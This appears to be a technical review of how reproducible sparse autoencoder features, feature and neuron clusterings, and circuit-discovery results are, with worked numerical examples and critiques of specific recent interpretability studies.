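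The classifier uses six statistics for each feature: how often it fires, its average strength, how much it contributes to the reconstruction, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder offset, and its *neighbor crowding*, which is the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the ten nearest decoder vectors in the same SAE. At k = 64, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.869, so it ranked a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 86.9% of the time. Firing frequency alone had an AUROC of 0.610.

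Crowding was the best single predictor of stability, at 0.816, and more crowded features were more stable. The other five statistics together still scored 0.837 without it, so much of its information overlaps with theirs.

The classifier also worked on larger models in the same family. On Pythia-160M it scored 0.846, compared with 0.852 for a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's typical values. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. It transferred less well between training lengths. A classifier trained on SAEs that had seen 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on SAEs that had seen a billion.

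### Do crowded features only seem stable?

The researchers had expected the opposite result. They thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while directions in a crowded region could rotate between runs.

Crowded features might seem stable simply because a crowded region always contains something nearby to match. Suppose the plane contains twelve evenly spaced decoder vectors instead of three. They are 30 degrees apart, so however the second dictionary is rotated, every vector has a match within 15 degrees, with a cosine of at least 0.966. All twelve features count as stable, although the data determine none of them.

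One way to test this explanation is to compare when the matched features fire. Suppose each point in the plane activates only the nearest of the twelve vectors, and the second dictionary is rotated by 7.5 degrees, the average distance to the nearest match. Each feature's on/off pattern then correlates at about 0.73 with that of its best match and 0.18 with that of its second-best. At 15 degrees, the maximum distance to the nearest match, both correlations are 0.45.

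Among the real features, by contrast, a stable feature's strengths had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its best match and at most 0.03 with those of its second-best match. Agreement was also higher in the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than in the least crowded tenth (0.87). This is good evidence that most stable features in crowded regions are the same feature in both runs.

The researchers also rotated one dictionary at random through all 512 dimensions, and crowding no longer predicted which features had the closest matches. This check is less informative because the rotation moves whole crowded regions away from each other, so it doesn't test what happens when vectors rotate within a region that both dictionaries share.

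The correlation check covers only stable features, so unstable features could still be different mixtures from a shared region. Features that fire on the same tokens might also have different effects on the model.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Whether a feature should return depends on whether the dictionary is *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the method's criteria determine it uniquely, up to the order and sign of its features. Song and colleagues base their account on a theorem from research on dictionary learning. It requires the *spark condition*: for a dictionary A and any two codes f and f′ with at most k non-zero entries each,

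if A f = A f′, then f = f′

In other words, no activation has two different sparse codes. The twelve vectors in the plane fail this condition at k = 2. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are consecutive, then a₁ + a₃ ≈ 1.73 a₂, so the same point has one code with two active features and another with one.

The condition holds exactly when every set of 2k decoder vectors is linearly independent, meaning that no vector in the set is a combination of the others. This makes sparsity essential, because 2k can't exceed the number of dimensions. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 is at the limit and k = 64 is far below it, which may help explain why so few features were stable at k = 256. The condition also requires the true features to be separate enough. The 20 synthetic features that shared a plane violate it, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

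For a dictionary of n features, the theorem says that there is a set of

k × C(n, k)²

codes that determines the dictionary, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. Any two dictionaries that meet the spark condition and reproduce the resulting activations exactly, using at most k features each time, must be the same up to order and scaling.

For the experiment with 16 features and three active at a time, this is 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes. With 16,384 features and k = 64, it is about 10³⁶³, more than anyone could collect. That many codes are sufficient but not always necessary, since Song and colleagues' SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features with only 50,000 data points. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, but the TopK SAEs in the 96-run study left about 11% of the variance unexplained. So the theorem shows that consistent features are possible in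 principle, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular SAE for a language model will find them.

### Dictionary size and rare features

In further synthetic experiments, Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with dictionaries that were too large or too small. With 160 features for 80 true ones, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. They found nearly all the true features but used the spare features differently in each run. With 80 features for 800 true ones, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60. A dictionary this small has to leave out or merge most of the true features, so many of them will be missing from any given run.

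SAEs also give disproportionately many features to the more common groups of true features. The number of SAE features for a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as common as another received about 25 times as many.

How often a feature fires also affects its stability in language models. Song and colleagues paired features between TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds. The average similarity was 0.51 for features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most common ones. A real feature can therefore be among the least likely to reappear in another run because it is rare.

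### When training misses the answer

Even if the data determine the dictionary, training may not find it. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows this using a million synthetic observations in 768 dimensions, each with about 60 active true features. TopK SAEs recovered 3,072 true features almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98. With 12,288, the similarity fell to 0.18, close to the 0.15 expected by chance. Another algorithm recovered nearly all the features in both cases.

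The data therefore contained enough information, and the features were sparse and well separated, but TopK training failed to find them. This is the clearest evidence against the premise that a well-trained SAE learns every direction in the activations.

One explanation is that training fixes each feature's direction too early. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, argues that random differences in the initial weights determine, early in training, which of a shared set of possible directions each feature takes. This fits Yeung's finding that noise in the first batch alone did as much damage as noise in every batch.

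### Features that split and recombine

There may be no right dictionary size for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes using *SAE stitching*, which adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some of the added features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction because they captured information it had missed. Others overlapped with features it already had and could replace them.

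The same study trained *meta-SAEs*, which are SAEs trained on another SAE's decoder vectors. They often broke a feature into smaller parts. For example, a feature for Einstein became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

A dictionary can therefore represent a feature as a sum of entries even when no single entry matches it. If the Einstein vector were an equal mix of three vectors at right angles to each other, its cosine with each would be 1/√3 = 0.58, below the usual threshold. But recombination probably explains only some of the features lost in retraining, since Yeung could rebuild only about 14% of them from a few features in the new SAE.

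Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that some of this splitting comes from the training objective. Dorrell studies dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty and asks which conditions the best ones must meet. For two features A and B that are each sometimes off, one of the conditions reduces to a simple rule. Let θ be the angle between their decoder vectors, z the strength of B on an input, and m the average of z over all inputs. Across the inputs where A is off,

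smallest z/m ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ largest z/m

Suppose A is "dog" and B is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so z is always zero. The rule then requires 1 − cos θ = 0, which means the two decoder vectors must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general "dog" feature and a separate "labrador" feature that fires only alongside it.

The L1 penalty causes this. Suppose the two vectors are at right angles and a labrador activates each at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single vector pointing along their sum would give the same reconstruction at strength √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favors a "labrador" feature that includes the dog direction, along with a "dog" feature that fires only for other dogs. Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

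Absorption can also prevent a match. If the dog part is twice as strong as the labrador part, the merged vector has a cosine of only 0.45 with the original labrador direction. An optimal SAE would then have no feature matching that direction, even if the model used it in every computation about labradors.

The same saving applies to any two features that fire together, so a larger dictionary always benefits from splitting features further. Dorrell shows that with no limit on size, there is an optimal dictionary that gives every separate direction in the data its own feature. Adding features therefore doesn't eventually lead to a natural set of units.

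Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations of the rule among about 14 million pairs of features on text like its training data, but did find violations on French and German text and on code. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so two different dictionaries could both meet them. They apply to the L1 objective, and Dorrell did not derive them for TopK SAEs.

### Three ways to make runs agree

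Researchers have tried to reduce the differences between runs by penalizing large weights, replacing the encoder, or combining several dictionaries.

| Remedy | Mechanism | Reported gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight regularization | Adds the squared size of the weights to the loss | Shared features rise from under 2% to about 35% of live features | About 90% of features stop working |
| Sparse coding | Calculates the best strengths for each activation separately | Average decoder similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average SAE tested | Slower training |
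| Pooling | Builds an SAE from features that recur across runs | Fewer unstable features with almost the same reconstruction | Several complete training runs |

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests the weight penalty on Pythia-70M. With decoder vectors fixed at length 1, the penalty acts only on the encoder and eliminates features that contribute little. At k = 40, it cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose only from fewer than about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare against an ordinary SAE of that size.

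They also tested *steering*, which adds a feature's decoder vector to the activations to push the model's text towards the feature's concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But this comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the regularized SAE, because they had no valid explanation. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

Choi and colleagues' sparse coding method replaces the encoder. For each activation, it searches for the strengths that best balance reconstruction and sparsity, then adjusts them to undo the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. It uses these strengths to update the dictionary, adding a penalty when two similar dictionary vectors are active together.

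The researchers compared the method with six types of SAE on two vision models and two small language models. The correlation between matched features' strengths was 35.9% higher than for the average SAE, a larger improvement than for decoder similarity. The gains over the strongest SAE on each measure were smaller, at 1.9% for decoder similarity and 13.3% for the correlation between strengths. The researchers did not test models with billions of parameters.

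The pooling method in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* works as follows:

1. Collect the features of several SAEs trained with different seeds.
2. Discard any feature whose cosine with one already collected is 0.7 or more.
3. Estimate how often each remaining feature appears across the runs.
4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent features and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

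The new SAE's reconstruction was nearly as good as the original's. Starting from the least frequent features instead gave a worse result than training an SAE from random weights for the same short time. On standard tests, the pooled SAE was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single feature (0.673 versus 0.656) but slightly worse at removing unwanted correlations (0.258 versus 0.269).

### Recovering structure or repeating a choice

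Runs can agree even when their features don't reflect the data. Fixing the seed makes them agree perfectly. In the plane without preferred directions, requiring one vector to follow a particular coordinate axis would also make every run agree, but the direction would come from that requirement. Separate evidence is therefore needed, beyond a high agreement score, to show that the features come from the data.

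Sparse coding has the best evidence of this kind because Choi and colleagues also tested it on synthetic data with known features, which it recovered almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. But the synthetic data consisted of sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes, and real activations may not have this structure.

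One of their experiments also shows how agreement can be misleading. On CLIP, a vision model, decoder similarity was higher without the penalty on similar vectors (0.85) than with it (0.78), but the dictionary trained with the penalty was more useful. Without the penalty, about 45% of the dictionary consisted of near-duplicates, which make matches easier to find, as in the crowded plane.

The evidence on weight regularization doesn't distinguish between two explanations. The surviving features may be the ones that the data determine best, or the penalty may just remove the rare features that vary most between runs. Comparing the result with an unregularized SAE of the same final size would help separate these explanations.

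Pooling selects features because they recur, so their recurrence in the new SAE is not independent evidence that they are real. Their recurrence shows which features a training method finds regularly, including any it regularly distorts. Some selected features also drifted during the brief final training towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

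Even an objective with a single best dictionary can impose its own structure. If every run reached the best solution under an L1 penalty, all of them might contain a "dog" feature that ignores labradors, because the penalty rules out a general "dog" feature that is active alongside a "labrador" feature. This would happen whether or not the model represents labradors as dogs. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activation for a labrador along the general dog direction and see whether the model's output changes as it does for other dogs.

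## Clusters of features and neurons

Individual features often do not reappear when an SAE is retrained. Groups of related features could be more stable, because two runs may split the same information into different features but still cover it with similar groups. However, forming a group takes several steps, and a small change can affect any of them.

### Why researchers group features

Besides making large dictionaries and circuit diagrams readable, grouping helps with concepts that need more than one feature. The months of the year, for example, form a ring in some models' activations. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the number of features that such a concept takes up. Suppose it varies in d dimensions, its activations have length t, and the SAE can use only k features for it at a time,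 where k is less than d. To keep the reconstruction error below ε, the SAE needs at least

C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

features, where C does not depend on ε. For a ring, d is 2. With k = 1, reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many features. If the features are evenly spaced, an error of at most 10% of the activation's length takes 32 features, and an error of 1% takes 315. If two features can fire together, three are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

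Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE features in Mistral 7B that responded to month names. The 12 largest contributors accounted for only 28% of the set's activity, so an analyst who examined only those 12 individually would miss most of it.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar fragmentation in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of their SAEs represented years with some features that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. The researchers also compared SAEs of different designs. Individual decoder vectors matched poorly between SAEs, but the SAEs arranged the activations for a single concept in much the same way.

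This suggests that the information in a group can persist when its features change, as with the reproducible regions of unstable features in GPT-2. It doesn't show that a clustering algorithm would find the same group each time, because the researchers chose the activations for each concept in advance. And SAEs that reconstruct activations well have to preserve much of their arrangement anyway.

### Where a small change can enter

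Most methods for clustering features follow the same steps:

1. Choose a measure of similarity and calculate it for every pair of features. If the measure depends on when features fire, a feature that crosses its cutoff on a few tokens changes the result.
2. Turn the similarities into a matrix of distances or a graph. If the graph links only pairs above a threshold, a tiny change in similarity can add or remove a link.
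3. Run a clustering algorithm. It may reach a different solution even when the similarities barely move, as k-means does on nearly symmetric data.
4. Name each cluster, usually from the inputs on which its features fire most strongly. A change in the top few examples can change the name even if the cluster stays the same.

Adding noise to the activations can't change clusters based on the decoder vectors of a fixed SAE, because those vectors don't depend on the activations. This stability follows from the design and isn't evidence that the clusters are meaningful, so testing them requires retraining the SAE.

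### Five measures of similarity

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Effect of slightly changed activations on a fixed SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | The directions of the two decoder vectors | None |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one feature fires when the other does | Changes when either feature crosses its cutoff |
| Correlation of strengths | Whether the two strengths rise and fall together | Moves with the strengths and can jump at a TopK cutoff |
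| Pointwise mutual information | How much more often the two fire together than chance predicts, on a log scale | Can change a lot if the features rarely fire together |
| Ising coupling | Whether the two still depend on each other once all other features are taken into account | Can change even if only other features are affected, because one model is fitted to all of them |

The *Ising model* comes from physics. It ignores strengths and sets s_i to 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The probability of a whole pattern of firing is then

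p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The term h_i accounts for how often feature i fires overall, and the coupling J_ij describes the direct dependence between features i and j. If J_ij is zero, knowing whether i fires doesn't help predict whether j fires once the states of all other features are known.

Suppose a is directly linked to b, and b to c, but a and c have no direct link. If each fires half the time and the on/off patterns of each linked pair have a correlation of 0.6, then a and c have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A graph with a correlation threshold of 0.35 would link a and c, even though their Ising coupling is zero.

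Features that cover different parts of a concept, such as Monday and Tuesday, seldom fire together, so their conditional co-activation is close to zero. The Ising model can represent this mutual exclusion as a negative coupling. Bhalla and colleagues therefore cluster features by the absolute value of their coupling.

One comparison used three features for each of three concepts (colors, days and temperature). Conditional co-activation and Ising couplings separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and the correlation between feature strengths failed to recover them. The correlation may have failed because, when two features cover neighboring parts of a range, one weakens as the other strengthens, even though both fire.

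This is weak evidence for a general ranking, because it covers only nine features and the researchers judged the result from heat maps rather than a numerical score. They also applied the Ising method to a whole SAE and recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, but they did not report whether a second run would return the same groups.

Negative couplings are also hard to estimate for rare features. If two independent features each fire on 0.1% of a million tokens, they should fire together about once, and there is a 37% chance they never do. Independence and mutual exclusion then look almost the same. If each fires on 1% of the tokens, they should fire together about 100 times, so a count of zero would be strong evidence of exclusion.

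The groupings also depend on the SAE's settings. In synthetic data with 48 known shapes, the Ising couplings separated the shapes most clearly when k was between about 8 and 16. Smaller values blurred the groups, and larger values broke them up.

### How one weak link merges two clusters

A threshold graph forms clusters the same way single linkage does, so one link is enough to merge two large clusters, even if most of their features have little in common.

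Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used such a graph for a network that plans a car's path. They kept the 258 of their SAE's 384 features that fired on between 0.5% and 50% of 106,360 driving scenes. They linked two features if the correlation between their on/off patterns reached a threshold, and they discarded groups of fewer than three features.

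| Threshold | Cluster sizes | Features in no cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 238 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 64, 36, 34, 27 | 97 |
| 0.40 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 | 130 |

At 0.20, weak links joined nearly everything into one cluster. At 0.35, the four clusters corresponded to slow straight driving, left turns, fast straight driving and right turns. At 0.40, all four remained with the same main route direction, but they kept only 122 of their 161 features.

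A link can depend on a single scene. Suppose two features each fire on 532 scenes, about 0.5% of the total, and fire together on 188 of them. Their correlation is 0.3501, just above the threshold. If one feature narrowly misses the TopK cutoff on one of the shared scenes, the correlation falls to 0.3486 and the link disappears.

If a single correlation above the threshold were the only link between the clusters of 64 and 36 features, it would merge them into a cluster of 100. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the merged and separate versions of the four-cluster grouping is only 0.63, even though just one of the 33,153 pairwise correlations moved across the threshold.

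A simple check can rule out this kind of instability. If no correlation changes by more than r, every pair at least r above the threshold τ stays linked, and no pair more than r below it becomes linked. So if the clusters are identical at thresholds τ − r and τ + r, the change can't alter the clusters at τ. In the self-driving network, the clusters at 0.35 and 0.40 have different members, so the check can't rule out instability at 0.375 when correlations shift by up to 0.025.

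Gagvani and colleagues also tried greedy modularity maximization, an algorithm that needs no correlation threshold. It merges groups as long as this raises the share of connections within groups above what chance would predict. After they matched its groups to the original clusters, 94.3% of features had the same label. It is unclear exactly what this figure means. They describe it as a share of the retained features, but 97 of those 258 features have no cluster at the 0.35 threshold, and no whole number out of either 258 or the remaining 161 rounds to 94.3%.

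The agreement is still encouraging, since putting every clustered feature in the largest cluster would match only 40% of the labels. But the researchers varied the threshold and the algorithm, not the activations. For each cluster, they also measured what share of the 50 scenes that activated it most had the same route direction. This score can't detect merging, because it was 100% even for the single cluster of 238 features.

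### Similar purity, different clusters

Purity has the same weakness in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, in which Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) clustered 2,048 features from an SAE for GPT-2 small. They described each feature by a graph of up to 30 tokens that often appear near where it fires, linking tokens that occur together. They compared these graphs, reduced the similarities to two dimensions and ran k-means with ten clusters.

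They then changed the similarity measure. The table shows the new clusters' agreement with the original clustering and their purity, based on whether each feature's tokens are mostly letters, numbers or symbols.

| Similarity measure | Purity | ARI with the original clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Original token graphs | 0.757 | – |
| Token graphs with labels shuffled | 0.768 | 0.618 |
| Overlap between lists of top tokens | 0.839 | 0.190 |
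| Token frequencies | 0.853 | 0.208 |
| Token co-occurrence | 0.769 | 0.030 |
| Token graphs with links removed | 0.754 | 0.088 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | 0.002 |

Switching to decoder cosine left purity almost unchanged, but the new clusters agreed with the originals no better than chance. In another variant, which used directed links, every cluster consisted mainly of "symbolic" features and purity was again 0.754, so this must be the overall share of symbolic features. Putting all 2,048 features in one cluster would give the same purity, so the original clusters' purity of 0.757 is very weak evidence of their quality.

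The study also relies on purity for much of its evidence of stability. Purity's standard deviation across ten k-means seeds was only 0.0019, but that doesn't show whether the same features stayed together.

The study reports an ARI of 0.944 for a test on Python code. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues describe this as evidence that the clusters are largely stable when activations are recomputed on new text. The procedure in their appendix tests much less than that:

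1. They ran 600 generated Python snippets through GPT-2 and recorded which features met the original selection criteria.
2. They found that 2,030 of the original 2,048 features did.
3. They took the similarities already calculated on the original text for these 2,030 features, then repeated the dimension reduction and k-means.

The new activations only determined which 18 features to leave out. They didn't affect the similarity of any remaining pair, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone rebuilt the token graphs from the code. The last two steps are slightly sensitive, though, since dropping fewer than 1% of the features brought the ARI below 1.

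### Features that belong to no cluster

HDBSCAN, another common clustering algorithm, can leave features out, unlike k-means. It looks for dense regions and labels everything outside them as noise.

In an informal experiment with decoder vectors from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of features as noise at every layer. In GPT-2 small, it placed at most about 35% of a layer's features in clusters. The clusters were often easy to interpret. One contained features for compass directions, and another had features for days of the week and one for "yesterday". So decoder cosine can recover some families, although it failed on Bhalla and colleagues' nine features.

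A stability score can be misleading when most features are labeled as noise. Suppose two runs on 10,000 features both label the same 9,000 as noise and sort the other 1,000 into unrelated clusters of ten. If the analyst counts the noise as one large cluster, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 0.999, even though the two runs agree on the real clusters no more than expected by chance. A study should therefore report which features both runs leave out, then calculate the ARI for the features that both runs cluster.

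Readable clusters should also be compared with a chance baseline, because people can find a theme in many random groups. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) clustered decoder vectors from Gemma-2-9B, looked for groups whose joint activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and selected thirteen clusters for detailed study. When Levinson divided the features at random into groups of the same sizes, three groups passed the same geometric screen.

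The random groups also did surprisingly well in a later test, which pushed the model's activations towards one corner of the shape and checked whether the model's text changed as expected. They scored between 0.15 and 0.36, while the eight eligible real clusters scored between 0.12 and 0.42. Without the random groups for comparison, most of the real clusters' scores would have looked like evidence of structure. The comparison tests whether the clusters are meaningful, but not whether they would reappear after a small change.

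### Automatic supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues grouped features into supernodes by hand, but a later method groups them automatically by their behavior. It runs each feature on short prompts built around different concepts, records the token where the feature is most active, and sorts the features by fixed rules.

These rules introduce new boundaries. For example, a feature that promotes a particular output word must have a consistency of at least 0.90 in where it peaks. If consistency is the share of ten prompts on which the feature peaks where expected, a feature that does so on nine of them will fail if one of those peaks moves.

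In tests on Gemma-2-2B that swapped named entities, such as one city for another, about 64% of the features carried over. The share was 80% to 92% in early layers and 0% to 50% in late ones. Some of this loss is appropriate because the new prompt has a different answer, so these figures don't measure stability under negligible changes.

Standard scores for attribution graphs can't settle the question either. They measure how much of the model's behavior passes through the features in the graph. In one graph with 172 features, three ways of grouping them gave almost the same scores because the graph contained the same features each time.

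### Clusters of neurons

Researchers clustered neurons before SAEs became common. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. They looked for groups of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network.

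The *normalized cut* measures how well a division achieves this:

ncut = Σ_i cut(A_i) / vol(A_i)

For each cluster A_i, cut(A_i) is the total strength of the connections that leave it, and vol(A_i) is the sum of its neurons' total connection strengths. A lower value means a cleaner division. Checking every possible division would take too long, so the researchers used *spectral clustering*. This method calculates a few coordinates for each neuron from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, then runs k-means on the coordinates.

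A low normalized cut could result simply from the range of weights in the network, since a few very large weights can create apparent groups by accident. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks too. Trained networks often had lower normalized cuts than their shuffled versions, which suggests that training arranged the weights into groups.

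This doesn't show that each neuron's cluster is stable, because two very different divisions can have the same normalized cut. Suppose neurons a and c are in one layer and b and d are in the next. The connections a–b and c–d have strength 1.01, while a–d and c–b have strength 1. The best division into two pairs is {a, b} and {c, d}, with a normalized cut of

2/4.02 + 2/4.02 = 0.995

If the two stronger weights fall to 0.99, the best division becomes {a, d} and {b, c}. The normalized cut is still 0.995, but each neuron is now paired with a different one, and the ARI between the old and new divisions is −0.5.

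Four neurons are too few to beat a shuffled baseline convincingly, but a larger network can have the same instability. If each neuron is replaced by a tightly connected module, and weak, nearly equal connections link the modules in the same pattern, the network will be far more clusterable than its shuffled versions. Splitting it into two clusters will still produce a division that depends on tiny differences between weights. Testing whether membership is stable requires clustering again after small weight changes and comparing the divisions. Changing only the activations would have no effect, because this method doesn't use them.

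### A test of the whole procedure

None of these studies adds noise to activations, recomputes the features and clusters them again. The Python test comes closest, but it reused the old similarities. A full test with a fixed SAE could work as follows:

1. Store the activations for a fixed set of text, read them with the SAE and cluster the features. This is the reference clustering.
2. Run the no-change control, which should give an ARI of 1. Then change only the clustering seed, ten times, to measure how much the algorithm varies by itself.
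3. Add random noise with a length of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of each activation's length. Put the changed activations back into the network and use KL divergence to confirm that its predictions barely change.
4. For each noise level, draw the noise at least ten times. Recompute the strengths, similarities and clusters each time, and report the spread of the results as well as the average.
5. Build a chance baseline by shifting each feature's strengths along the text by a different random amount. This preserves how often each feature fires but breaks the relationships between features. Run the same noise test on the shifted data.

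The ARI already corrects for random labels, but the procedure may still return similar clusters for reasons unrelated to co-activation, such as grouping features by how often they fire. If the ARI is no higher on the real data than on the shifted data, the stability is not evidence that the features are related.

One final ARI wouldn't show where a failure began, so each stage needs its own score:

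| Stage | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading features | Active sets for the same token | Average Jaccard index |
| Calculating similarities | Similarities for the same pair of features | Typical and largest change |
| Building the graph | Links before and after the noise | Jaccard index of the links |
| Clustering | Cluster labels for the same features | ARI, with unclustered features reported separately |
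| Naming | Names given by someone who doesn't know which run a cluster came from | Share of matched clusters with the same meaning |

If the similarities barely change but the adjusted Rand index (ARI) falls sharply, the likely cause is a weak link or a near-tie in the clustering algorithm. If the active sets already differ, a better clustering algorithm may not help.

A refit test would also retrain the SAE on the noisy activations, with the same seed and with new ones. The original and retrained dictionaries would contain different features, so an ARI for features could include only those with a match in both. That would favor the most stable features, and the researcher would have to report how many were left out.

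Comparing inputs instead avoids this problem. Gagvani and colleagues assigned each driving scene to the cluster whose features were most active on average. If a researcher did this with both dictionaries, every scene would have a label from each run, and the ARI between the two sets of labels could be computed without matching features.

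## Circuits under small changes

A circuit search also uses a cutoff. Even a small language model can have tens of thousands of connections between its components, so the search scores each connection by its effect on a task and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A small change in the scores can replace part of the circuit, much as a small change can alter which features a TopK SAE activates. How much this matters depends on whether the new circuit describes a different computation or the same one in a different way.

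### From scores to a circuit

Subject–verb agreement is a common test task. After "The book on the table", a model should prefer singular verbs, and after "The books on the table" it should prefer plural ones. A researcher might use the singular prompt as the *clean* input and the plural prompt as the *corrupted* input.

The search treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are MLP layers and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer), and each edge carries one node's output to another node. The search then has three steps:

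1. Score every edge. Run the model on the clean prompt, but replace what the edge carries with what it carried on the corrupted prompt. The score is the resulting change in the model's preference for singular verbs.
2. Average each edge's scores over many pairs of prompts.
3. Keep the edges with the largest average effects, and drop any that are left unconnected.

If x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one, M_e what edge e carries and Y the model's preference, the score in step 1 is

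S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Calculating this exactly takes up to two runs of the model for every edge and every example. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 examples would take up to about 65 million runs. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) approximates the result with much less computation. It multiplies the change in what the edge carries by a gradient, which measures how steeply the model's preference responds to that edge at the clean prompt. The estimate can be badly wrong if the response is curved, so *EAP-IG* (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

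### When two scores swap places

Suppose a circuit keeps the 100 edges with the highest average scores. The 100th edge scores 0.101 and the 101st scores 0.099. On a new batch of prompts, the higher score falls by 0.0011 and the lower one rises by the same amount, so the two edges swap places. The circuit now contains a different edge, but that edge has almost the same effect as the one it replaced.

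A single swap leaves 99 of the 100 edges in place. More edges can change when many scores lie close to the cutoff. Suppose 20 edges in the circuit score 0.101, 20 edges outside it score 0.099, and the scores of the other 80 edges in the circuit add up to 18. The same small shift can replace 20 edges, which lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.67. If the edges' effects add up, the circuit's total effect falls by 0.2%, from 20.02 to 19.98.

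The combined effect of two edges isn't always the sum of their separate effects. The edges may carry the same information, so that either is enough, or they may work only as a pair. A researcher therefore has to run the new circuit to measure the effect of the swap.

### How much circuits vary in practice

The most direct measurements come from *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), which studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. Besides subject–verb agreement, it used two other standard tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" with the right name, here "Anna". In the greater-than task, the model completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year.

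Even when scores for GPT-2 small were calculated exactly, without gradient approximation, they varied from input to input, often with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An edge can matter more for some sentences than for others, so this variation isn't an error in itself, but it limits how well an average can rank two similar edges. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 0.101 and 0.099, each edge's scores have a standard deviation of half their mean, and the two edges' scores vary independently. The measured averages come out in the wrong order about 39% of the time with 100 examples, 19% with 1,000, and 0.2% with 10,000. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 1,000 examples still give the wrong order 33% of the time.

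Next, the researchers repeated the whole EAP-IG search on changed data. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws examples at random from the original dataset and allows repeats. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. *Circuit error* is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

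| Change to the data | Jaccard index, all tasks tested | Jaccard index without subject–verb agreement | Circuit error without subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 | 38% |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 15% |

The last two columns show the paper's results averaged over the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three tests. These averages are fairer to compare because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

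Méloux and colleagues conclude that sampling noise changes individual edges, while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in meaning. The low score for bootstrapping is puzzling because bootstrapping only reuses existing examples. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the circuit error was 66% with bootstrapping and 15% with newly generated data. Resampling alone shouldn't quadruple the error, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, and the ranking in the table may not hold elsewhere.

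Some of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two-thirds of the prompts is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. GPT-2 small did better on indirect objects, with an error of 11% and a Jaccard index of 0.67, and on subject–verb agreement every bootstrap sample gave the same circuit. But circuits with lower error could also be unstable. On the greater-than task, the two Llama models had errors of only 21%, yet their Jaccard indices were 0.42 and 0.33.

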